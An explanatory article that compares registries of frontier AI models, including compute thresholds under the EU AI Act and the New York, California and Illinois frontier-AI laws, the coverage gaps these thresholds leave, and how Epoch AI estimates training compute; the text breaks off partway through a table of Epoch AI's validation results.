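# Registries of frontier AI systems and the coverage gaps of threshold-based tracking

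## What a threshold registry is and what counts as a gap in it

A registry of frontier AI systems is a maintained list of the most capable AI models, or of the companies that build them. Governments keep some of these lists under statute, and researchers keep others on their own initiative. In most cases a model or company belongs on the list once it passes a fixed threshold, usually for the amount of computation used to train a model. Some laws add a second threshold for the developer's annual revenue.

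Similar registries are common outside AI. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) describes precedents from medicine, nuclear materials and chemicals. For example, the European Union requires suppliers to register any chemical they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year. Tonnage is easy to measure but only loosely related to how poisonous a substance is. AI registries similarly rely on measures that are easy to apply but only loosely related to how dangerous a system is.

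### Three things called a registry

Under the EU's AI Act, each registry entry is a model, and developers must notify the European Commission when they are developing a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. New York's RAISE Act registers companies instead. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must register by January 1, 2027 if they and their affiliates earn over $500 million a year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The word "registry" also covers databases that researchers compile without legal power. One is run by the research group Epoch AI, which had identified at least 201 models trained with more than 10^23 operations and another 126 possible ones, according to The Stack's 2025 article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

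These arrangements give an official different kinds of information. A register of companies supplies a name and a contact, and one entry can cover any number of models. A notification identifies a particular model, possibly months before its release. A research database can include models whose developers never filed anything, but only to the extent that developers publish details or outsiders can estimate them. A model can therefore appear in one list and not the other two without anyone having broken a rule.

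### Training compute

An AI model consists largely of numerical values called parameters, and training adjusts those values as the model processes data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define training compute as the total number of operations a computer performs during training. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A FLOP count is a total, not a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so in a week at full speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

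For the standard type of language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Passing the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find the corrections takes about four more.

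Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient worked case because Meta published both inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the model has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's own figure is also 3.8 × 10^25, almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well under half the 10^26 threshold that New York and California use.

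The formula assumes that every parameter is used to process every token. In mixture-of-experts models, only a fraction of the parameters are active for each token. *UberWeb* (2026), which estimates the compute behind a range of open models, counts only the active parameters for these models. Using the total would overstate the compute, perhaps by a lot.

If the parameter or token count is missing, training compute can be estimated from the hardware instead. The European Commission (2025), in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of its examples is an unnamed language model whose training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At 989 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 6.5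 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers may use either method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. That margin is generous for a strict threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Sources also disagree about what to include in the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on a large amount of general data. They argue that later fine-tuning usually adds around 1%, and that measuring it again for every variant of a model would be a heavy burden. The Commission's guidelines count nearly everything that contributes to a model's capabilities, including the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even samples the developer later discarded. But they exclude the computation used to train the "parent" model in distillation, where a new model learns from the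 outputs of an existing one. Much of a distilled model's ability can therefore come from computation that isn't counted in its total.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The main advantage of a compute threshold is timing. A large training run requires thousands of chips and a lot of money, so developers work out its size beforehand and can tell a regulator early on that a model will cross the threshold. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, and they are also hard to standardise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that two competent evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same system, which is a problem when the result decides whether a law applies.

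Outsiders can check compute too, up to a point. Cloud companies bill their customers by chip-hours, so their records allow a rough calculation of the total without access to the model's code or data. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU's regime, the UK's voluntary one and the American executive order of 2023, since revoked, all relied on figures the developers reported themselves. Billing records are available now, but each covers a single provider. They miss chips that a developer owns, and nobody routinely adds up a run split between several clouds. Since some of the largest developers train in their own data centres, the external check is weakest for some of the companies the thresholds target.

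Compute also correlates with spending. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a final training run costs roughly $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming rental prices they call optimistic. A threshold at either level exempts most universities and small firms from the paperwork, at least until chips get cheaper.

Compute is still not a good measure of danger, and its defenders do not claim that it is. Heim and Koessler describe a series of loose correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's "loss", or prediction error, lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. But capabilities can jump while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can cope. They conclude that a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve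 proper testing.

More recent work mostly keeps that conclusion but adds to the list of weaknesses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) prefers to define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. It treats pre-training compute as a good example of how a proxy can go wrong, but accepts that there is a reason measurable proxies are more common in regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) still considers compute thresholds a useful pre-screen at the training stage, but finds that no existing threshold covers the computation a model uses when it runs. This omission matters because developers can reach a given capability with less training by letting the model compute for longer on each answer.

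The case for using compute is that regulators can get the figure early and at little cost. Getting it early is a serious advantage for a registry, since a list that fills up only after models are released is of little use for preparation. But a compute threshold misses models that are dangerous at low compute.

### The two founding proposals

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They proposed a national registry with a threshold slightly above GPT-4's level, defined by both size and capabilities. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would keep the model itself.

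Enforcement would come largely through the market. The proposal would make it unlawful to deploy an unregistered model above the threshold, or to buy services based on one, so a developer would in effect have to register before release. It sets no timetable for updating an entry.

Hadfield and colleagues expected most of those who complied to be harmless. They thought a registry would be useful partly because it would expose companies that tried to evade a simple requirement. This is plausible for a model whose paying customers ask for proof of registration, but less so for one that a small group trains and uses privately, because only someone who already knows the model exists would notice that it is missing from the list.

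McKernon and colleagues turned the idea into a detailed design in September 2024. Hadfield was a co-author, and the other two authors of the 2023 essay collaborated on it. Their illustrative rule has several triggers, any one of which would be enough:

- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data;
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, if the model's training data come mainly from a high-risk field such as biology, chemical weapons or cyberattack, or if the model has proved able to make work in such a field easier.

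The last trigger is a thousand times lower than the first, which implies that a single threshold for all models would miss some of the ones that matter.

The registry would record far more than the 2023 version. Besides the developer's legal identity and contact details, an entry would give the model's total and active parameters, the compute used in training and later modification, the amount and types of training data, and a general description of the architecture. Developers would also state whether the parameters are publicly available and describe their security measures, the results of any tests they had run, the model's main uses and how they monitor it after release. The proposal would not require any particular test, on the grounds that the science of evaluation is too immature. A developer that had never tested for a dangerous capability could therefore file a complete and truthful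 entry that doesn't mention it.

Developers would register each model before deploying it publicly, then confirm or correct its entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought yearly updates would leave entries out of date. They also considered quarterly updates, which the US Commerce Department was then proposing for its own reporting rule, but judged that these would be a constant burden and add little safety information. Firms that failed to register would be fined a percentage of their turnover, and business customers would have to verify that the models they used were registered.

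### Coverage and its gaps

A registry's coverage is the share of the systems it is meant to track that it actually lists. If 40 models exceed the threshold and the registry lists 34 of them, coverage is 85% and six models are missing. Some of their developers may have filed late or counted compute differently, and others may be concealing their models. The remedy in each case is enforcement, but someone must first identify the missing models. Estimating coverage requires an independent count of the models above the threshold, because the registry's own records do not include the missing ones.

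Now suppose that three more models, all below the threshold, could each help an attacker do serious damage. The coverage calculation excludes them, so if the six late developers file tomorrow, coverage will rise to 100% even though these three remain unregistered. Better enforcement would not change this because their developers have no duty to file. Registering them would require a different rule.

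The term "coverage gap" refers both to systems above the threshold that are missing from the registry and to dangerous systems below the threshold. A high coverage figure is evidence only about the first kind of gap.

### Warning time

What a gap costs depends on how long the authorities have to prepare. Warning time is the interval between an authority's first knowledge of a dangerous capability and the moment the system can cause harm:

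warning time = date harm becomes possible − date the authority knows

Warning time can be negative, as in this invented example. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and releases it on March 10, 2027 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. The model is very good at breaking into hospital software, a capability the developer never tested for. Harm is possible from March 10, but the authority receives no notification and learns of the capability only on April 28, when investigators trace an attack back to the model. The warning time is therefore minus 49 days. If an outside laboratory had tested the model and alerted the authority on the day of release, the warning time would have been zero. It would have been positive only if someone had told the authority before March 10, which nobody had a duty to do.

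Suppose a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the same release date. Its developer notifies the authority on January 15, and tests on February 20 reveal the capability. By the time of release, the authority has known about the model for 54 days, but its warning time is only 18 days because it had just a name and a compute figure until February 20. Registration gave the authority the chance to ask for tests, but without those tests the entry would have given no warning of the capability.

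McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also do damage before release, if its developer lost control of it during testing or its parameters leaked. They note that American drug companies register new drugs before clinical trials, and pesticide makers register their products before manufacture. They still chose deployment as the deadline for registering AI models because earlier registration would demand much more of governments and developers. Under that deadline, a model could be stolen before the authority knew it existed, even if the developer had followed every rule.

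A short-warning risk is one whose warning time is too short for authorities or defenders to prepare, so whether a given interval is long enough depends on the threat. If the hospitals in the example need 30 days to repair their software, 18 days is too few, and the registered model is also a short-warning risk. The open release makes the risk worse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access when it discovers a problem, but once copies of the parameters are circulating, there is no single place to cut off access, and the hospitals must finish their repairs while attackers already have the model.

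## What current laws require developers to register

Current laws require developers to report far less than the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed would. A developer that notifies the European Union must supply a compute figure and explain how it reached it. A company that registers in New York supplies names, addresses and a list of its owners. California, the first American state to pass a law of this kind, has no register.

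### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission designates it as equivalent to such a model. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities unless its developer can show otherwise.

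Article 52, as published on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the threshold or the developer learns that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission interprets this to mean that developers should estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts and notify if the estimate is above 10^25. A developer whose estimate is lower must keep monitoring its compute use in case the model crosses the threshold later. The guidelines do not bind developers or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

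A hypothetical training run on 100,000 Nvidia H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. It would pass 10^25 FLOP on its third day and finish at 2 × 10^26 FLOP after about 58 days. If the developer finished its compute estimate on the day training started and took the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the notice would still arrive about 44 days before training ended.

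The notice can be very short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers should file it through EU SEND, a secure document platform, and include the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how they calculated it, including any approximations. Developers provide information about capabilities later, for example in the Model Report that signatories of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice submit through the same platform.

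A developer can use its notification to argue that the model does not belong in the class. It has to prove this, and the guidelines advise it to send actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details of the architecture, training data and expected tools. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have made a powerful model safe. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the request. Under these rules, a developer has to describe a model's capabilities in the initial notice only if it is arguing that they are modest.

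This procedure should become more useful as the technology advances. The Commission treats "the most advanced models" as a moving standard, so a model that barely crosses 10^25 several years from now may have a good case for leaving the class. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation.

The Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the first list or specify what an entry should contain.

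### What counts toward the total

Developers can estimate compute from their hardware or from parameter and token counts, but what they include matters more than which method they use. The European Commission counts compute used to generate private synthetic data toward the systemic-risk threshold, though this rule has a loophole.

A developer that uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to adjust a model's parameters and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic training text has a total of 1.1 × 10^25 and must notify. But the guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that such data may be indistinguishable from other online data. On that wording, the developer could bring its total back to 9 × 10^24 by publishing the text, without changing the model.

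If a developer merges two models by averaging their parameters, it must add together the compute used to train each one. Two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP therefore produce a merged model above the threshold, although neither original model crossed it. Compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and the separate "reward models" that score outputs during training does not count. Among the operations that do count, less precise ones have the same weight as more precise ones, even though they are cheaper to run.

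The American state laws have much shorter counting rules. The text of New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It does not cover synthetic data or merging, or specify an estimation method or margin of error. A state office can write rules to fill these gaps, but until it does, a developer could reasonably calculate different totals for the EU and New York.

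### European models below 10^25

A much larger class of ordinary general-purpose models falls below the systemic-risk class. The guidelines treat a model as likely to belong to this larger class if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, or text-prompted images or video. That amount of compute is typical of models with about a billion parameters, but the amount of training data matters as much as size. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has only 600 million parameters but reaches 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Another, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, reaches only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

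Under the guidelines, a system that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP. Models built solely for playing chess, forecasting the weather or simulating physical systems are not considered general-purpose either. A model below the 10^23 FLOP threshold can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

Developers of ordinary general-purpose models do not have to notify anyone. They must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request. They must also give information to companies that build on the model, and developers based outside the EU need a representative there. Officials might learn a lot about a model from the documentation, but the AI Office can request it only from developers it already knows about.

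Open-source developers need only the copyright policy and the training-data summary if their licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model and they do not charge for it. A model with downloadable parameters does not qualify for this exemption if its licence forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

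The Commission can designate a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a large impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. These criteria are broad enough to cover a capable model trained with little compute, but the Commission has to learn of the model before it can apply them.

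If the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the developer's duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. But if a developer should have notified the Commission and did not, its duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. From August 2, 2026, according to the guidelines, the Commission can also fine that developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

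A model can also belong to the systemic-risk class without being presumed or designated to be in it. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP matched the best in the world, it would have high-impact capabilities and so would belong in the class immediately under Article 51. But under the guidelines, until the Commission adopts other triggers, a developer has to notify it only when a model crosses 10^25 FLOP or when the developer makes a large enough modification to a model already in the class. On this reading, the developer would have to assess and reduce the model's risks without having to tell the Commission that the model exists.

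Overall, the European system is better at removing models from the class than at adding them. A developer whose model crosses the threshold but poses little risk has a strong incentive to say so and a procedure for doing it. A developer whose model is dangerous but falls below the threshold has a strong incentive not to disclose the danger, and the Commission and the panel are left to find the model.

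### Modified models

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training new ones. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal "provider" of the modified model only if the change is significant. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission.

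The modifier often does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. In that case, it should use a third of the relevant threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The threshold rises with the original model's training compute because, according to the Commission, the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. This produces strange results for very large models. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, and a third of that is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify that model without reaching the threshold, but would have to notify the Commission if it used the same amount to train a new general-purpose model.

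The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third test and calls the test mainly forward-looking. It also assumes that smaller modifications will not significantly alter a model's capabilities or risks. If developers can make significant changes with little additional training, the rule will miss those changes.

### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that define frontier models and their developers in nearly identical terms. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and a large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500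 million in the preceding calendar year.

Some of the duties in these laws apply to all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, though newspaper accounts often describe them all as applying only to the largest companies. The table draws on the Senate's text of the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

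| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register by filing a disclosure statement | Large frontier developers | No such duty | From January 1, 2027, renewed every two years | From January 1, 2027, renewed every year |
| Publish a transparency report by the time of release | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
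| Publish a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months by default | Every three months by default | Every three months by default |
| Hire an independent auditor | Large frontier developers | No such duty | No such duty | Yearly from 2028 |

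Illinois became the third state to act when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law goes further than the other two by requiring audits. The text of the Act applies the 2028 date only to the framework and the audit, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, a law firm's summary written before the governor signed, also applies it to the transparency reports.

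For smaller frontier developers, the transparency report is the main disclosure. It must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. These details don't show how capable or dangerous the model is, and the report doesn't have to state the training compute. Only large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

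An incident counts as critical only if it involves catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen model parameters or loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition applies only to frontier models. California and Illinois encourage but do not require developers to report incidents involving smaller foundation models, and New York's law has no equivalent provision.

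California's whistleblower rules protect certain employees who report catastrophic risks from any foundation model, including those trained with less than 10^26 operations. The employer must still be a frontier developer, so an engineer at a company that has only trained smaller models gets no protection from this part of the law.

### What New York's register contains

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The register belongs to DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The state announced DIGIT's first full-time hire only that September, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although department staff had already begun preparing for the law.

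From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to include the company's legal identity and trading names, its principal address and New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must list only owners of 50% or more.

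The statute does not require the statement to name any models, so a company that trains five more frontier models after registering would have no reason to update the minimum entry. DIGIT can demand more information on its form, so the register may contain more than the minimum. DIGIT must also publish a list of the developers that have filed. Details of individual models would come from other filings and from the developer's own website.

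Failing to file can cost $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, so a year of penalties is about half a percent of that. The state attorney general can seek more from a large frontier developer that fails to file a required document, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The prohibition on operating without a statement is probably the more serious threat. The Act also has a small drafting problem, since it applies the daily penalty to anyone operating a "large frontier model" without a statement but never defines that term. The Illinois law has the same wording.

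The attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident or publish a transparency report breaks the law, but the Act sets no civil penalty for it.

### How the states chose their limits

New York came close to covering some much smaller models. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on December 19, 2025 defined a frontier model in two ways, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. One definition required more than 10^26 operations and compute costs above $100 million. The other covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. A large developer was one that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on frontier training.

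Hochul signed that version with a memorandum complaining that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed on changes with the legislature. The final version, signed on March 27, 2026 according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, uses California's thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the new revenue test narrows the group of developers with additional obligations.

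The final text of New York's law omits the distillation clause, its only provision written for models that get their abilities from a larger one. The change made the law easier to follow for companies that operate in both states. A distilled model still counts if its own training passes 10^26 operations, but distillation is attractive largely because it needs much less than that.

The law is less clear about fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. The state laws add the compute a developer uses for modifications to that of the original training run, so the modified model is presumably still a frontier model. But New York defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations. The natural reading is that a company that downloads such a model and uses 10^22 FLOP to modify it isn't a frontier developer and has no obligations to the state.

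California's legislators knew that their threshold would exclude some developers. They wrote in their findings that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, in which case the state may need more legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify this.

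These instructions favour compute and revenue over capability tests because a developer can know both before training starts. They also direct the department to keep the definitions focused on models and developers at the frontier. An annual review on those terms may keep the threshold from becoming obsolete, but it seems unlikely to extend the law to the smaller models the legislature warned about. Any change would still need new legislation, whereas the European Commission can revise its threshold by delegated act.

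### The revoked federal order

The United States briefly had a federal reporting rule. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. McKernon and colleagues later used the same two thresholds in their proposal.

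Under the order, companies would have reported planned and ongoing training, who held the model's parameters, how they protected them, and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a sufficiently large computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power, which would have given officials some advance idea of who could train a large model.

The figures were to apply until the Commerce Department replaced them. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department finished a permanent reporting rule. The three states have since adopted the general threshold of 10^26, but not the lower one for biology.

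### China and South Korea

Under Article 17 of China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. This requirement doesn't depend on compute. The rules for algorithm filings require the provider's name, the type of service, its field of use, the kind of algorithm and a self-assessment.

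The measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Chinese register can therefore include a chatbot built on a very small model but omit a far more powerful model that a company uses only internally. This design is reasonable for supervising what the public reads and hears. For tracking dangerous capabilities, it leaves a different gap from a compute threshold, because the size of a model's audience is a poor guide to what one skilled user could do with it.

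South Korea's law is closer to those of the American states. The *AI Basic Act*, in force since January 22, 2026, places safety duties on operators of AI systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a threshold set by presidential decree. Operators must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. As in Europe, these duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

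### Four models under the rules

Four hypothetical models show how the thresholds work together. Each developer offers its model in both the EU and New York during 2027, and none is connected to the others.

Suppose a company with $4 billion in annual revenue trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, 20 times the EU threshold. The company must notify the Commission, ideally before training begins. It could contest the classification but would almost certainly fail, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. In New York, the company must register, publish a safety framework and a full transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of risks from its internal use of the model.

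A start-up with $50 million in revenue trains an identical model. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chips would cost about $140 million, which it could raise from investors. Its European duties are the same as the rich company's. In New York it must publish the basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it does not have to register, so DIGIT would not find it in the public register.

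The revenue test also delays coverage. If the start-up's sales pass $500 million in August 2027, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2028, because the test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. Investment does not count as revenue, and a wealthy shareholder's revenue counts only if the shareholder controls the start-up or both are under common control. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the start-up's $140 million in compute spending would have made it a large developer from the beginning.

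A third developer releases an open-weight language model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. In the EU, it is an ordinary general-purpose model because its training compute is 20% below the notification threshold. The developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model's licence fails the open-source test, the developer must also prepare the technical documentation. The developer has no obligations under New York's law because the model used less than a tenth of the compute needed to meet that law's threshold.

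Suppose another company downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The combined total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If the original developer had done this extra training, it would have had to notify the Commission. But the extra training used slightly less than a third of the original compute, so under the indicative test the second company does not become the model's provider. The Commission could still designate the modified model, but nobody has a clear duty to tell it that the model exists.

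The last model designs biological sequences. Its developer trained it on DNA and protein data with 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the EU's indicative figure for general-purpose models. But it produces only sequences, not language, images or video, and performs only a narrow set of tasks. The guidelines do not discuss biology specifically, but by analogy with their examples of weather and physics models, this one falls outside the rules on general-purpose AI. In New York, its training compute is 1/200 of the threshold.

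| Model | European Union | New York | Revoked US federal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, developer with $4 billion in revenue | Notify the Commission within two weeks | Register; publish a framework and full transparency report; send risk summaries; report incidents | Report to the federal government |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, start-up with $50 million in revenue | Notify the Commission within two weeks | No registration; publish a basic transparency report; report incidents | Report to the federal government |
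| Open-weight language model, 8 × 10^24 FLOP | No notification; copyright policy and public training-data summary | Nothing | Nothing |
| Biology model, 5 × 10^23 FLOP | Nothing under the general-purpose rules | Nothing | Report to the federal government |

The open-weight language model and the biology model are both missing from the European list. The Commission can designate the language model if it learns that the model is unusually capable. Copies might already be in circulation by then, because the designation would come after release, but it would still bring the developer under the systemic-risk rules. The Commission cannot designate the biology model, because its power extends only to general-purpose models.

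More compute would not necessarily change that. A new version trained on the same kind of data with a thousand times as much compute, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, would be far above every threshold in the table. It would still fall outside the European rules if it remained a narrow tool. In New York, coverage would depend on whether DIGIT and the courts regarded biological sequences as a "broad data set" and sequence design as a sufficiently wide range of tasks. The revoked order avoided this question because its test considered only the main kind of training data and the amount of compute.

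## Independent counts of large models and how much they miss

Officials would need an independent count to check these official registers for missing models. The obvious candidate is Epoch AI's public database, which Epoch AI describes as non-exhaustive.

### How the search works

To find models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI looked in three places. It began with recent releases from companies it knew had enough chips for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It reviewed those releases exhaustively and briefly checked other developers in its database.

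Second, the group searched leaderboards, which helped it find models from lesser-known developers. A model became a candidate if it scored at least as well on a common test as the weakest of three early models that Epoch AI puts at or above 10^25: the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. The group set a lower bar on leaderboards that focus on Chinese models, where it examined every model that beat ones known to fall just short of 10^25, such as Llama 3 70B. Third, it checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share model parameters.

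All three routes lead to models that somebody wants the public to notice. They miss any model that a company trains for its own use without publishing scores or releasing anything.

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes how Epoch AI built its first list of models above 10^23 FLOP. The group searched the web in 15 languages besides English and read the top 100 results for each of a few keywords. Searches in Chinese were especially productive, and searching Baidu for terms such as "trillion parameter" turned up many large models the group had never heard of. An automated version of this search now runs every week. Epoch AI generally adds major models to its database within two weeks of release, but *Inclusion*, its guide to what the database covers, says less prominent ones can take months.

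This kind of search does not work for some products. Rahman and colleagues give the example of Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, which might have been a renamed OpenAI model or a custom model of Salesforce's own. Security companies such as Darktrace and McAfee also disclose few technical details. The three researchers say they don't know how many models laboratories train and keep secret.

### Estimating compute from test scores

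Counting large models requires finding them and working out whether each one is above the threshold. Epoch AI's *Estimation* sets out an order of preference for the second step. The group uses the developer's own compute figure if there is one. Otherwise it multiplies out the parameters and training tokens, or, if it can't do that, works from the chips and training time.

Even the hardware method usually needs some guesswork. For one early image model, the developer reported using about 2,500 days of Nvidia V100 chip time but did not say what share of the chips' peak speed it had achieved. Epoch AI assumed 30% and estimated 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50%, so the true figure could be up to two-thirds higher.

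Developers of many commercial models disclose neither the hardware nor the size, so Epoch AI infers compute from how well the models perform on standard tests, such as MMLU for general knowledge and GPQA for graduate-level science. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find how much compute usually goes with the score of a model whose compute is unknown. The final estimate is the median across tests, so results of 2 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP would give 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

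Estimating compute from scores only works if models with equal scores needed roughly equal compute. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same scores with less compute, so the group fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because it thought the models with unknown compute were probably at least that efficient too.

Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute, leaving each model or family out of the data when estimating its compute. The last column shows the estimate divided by the true figure.

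| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
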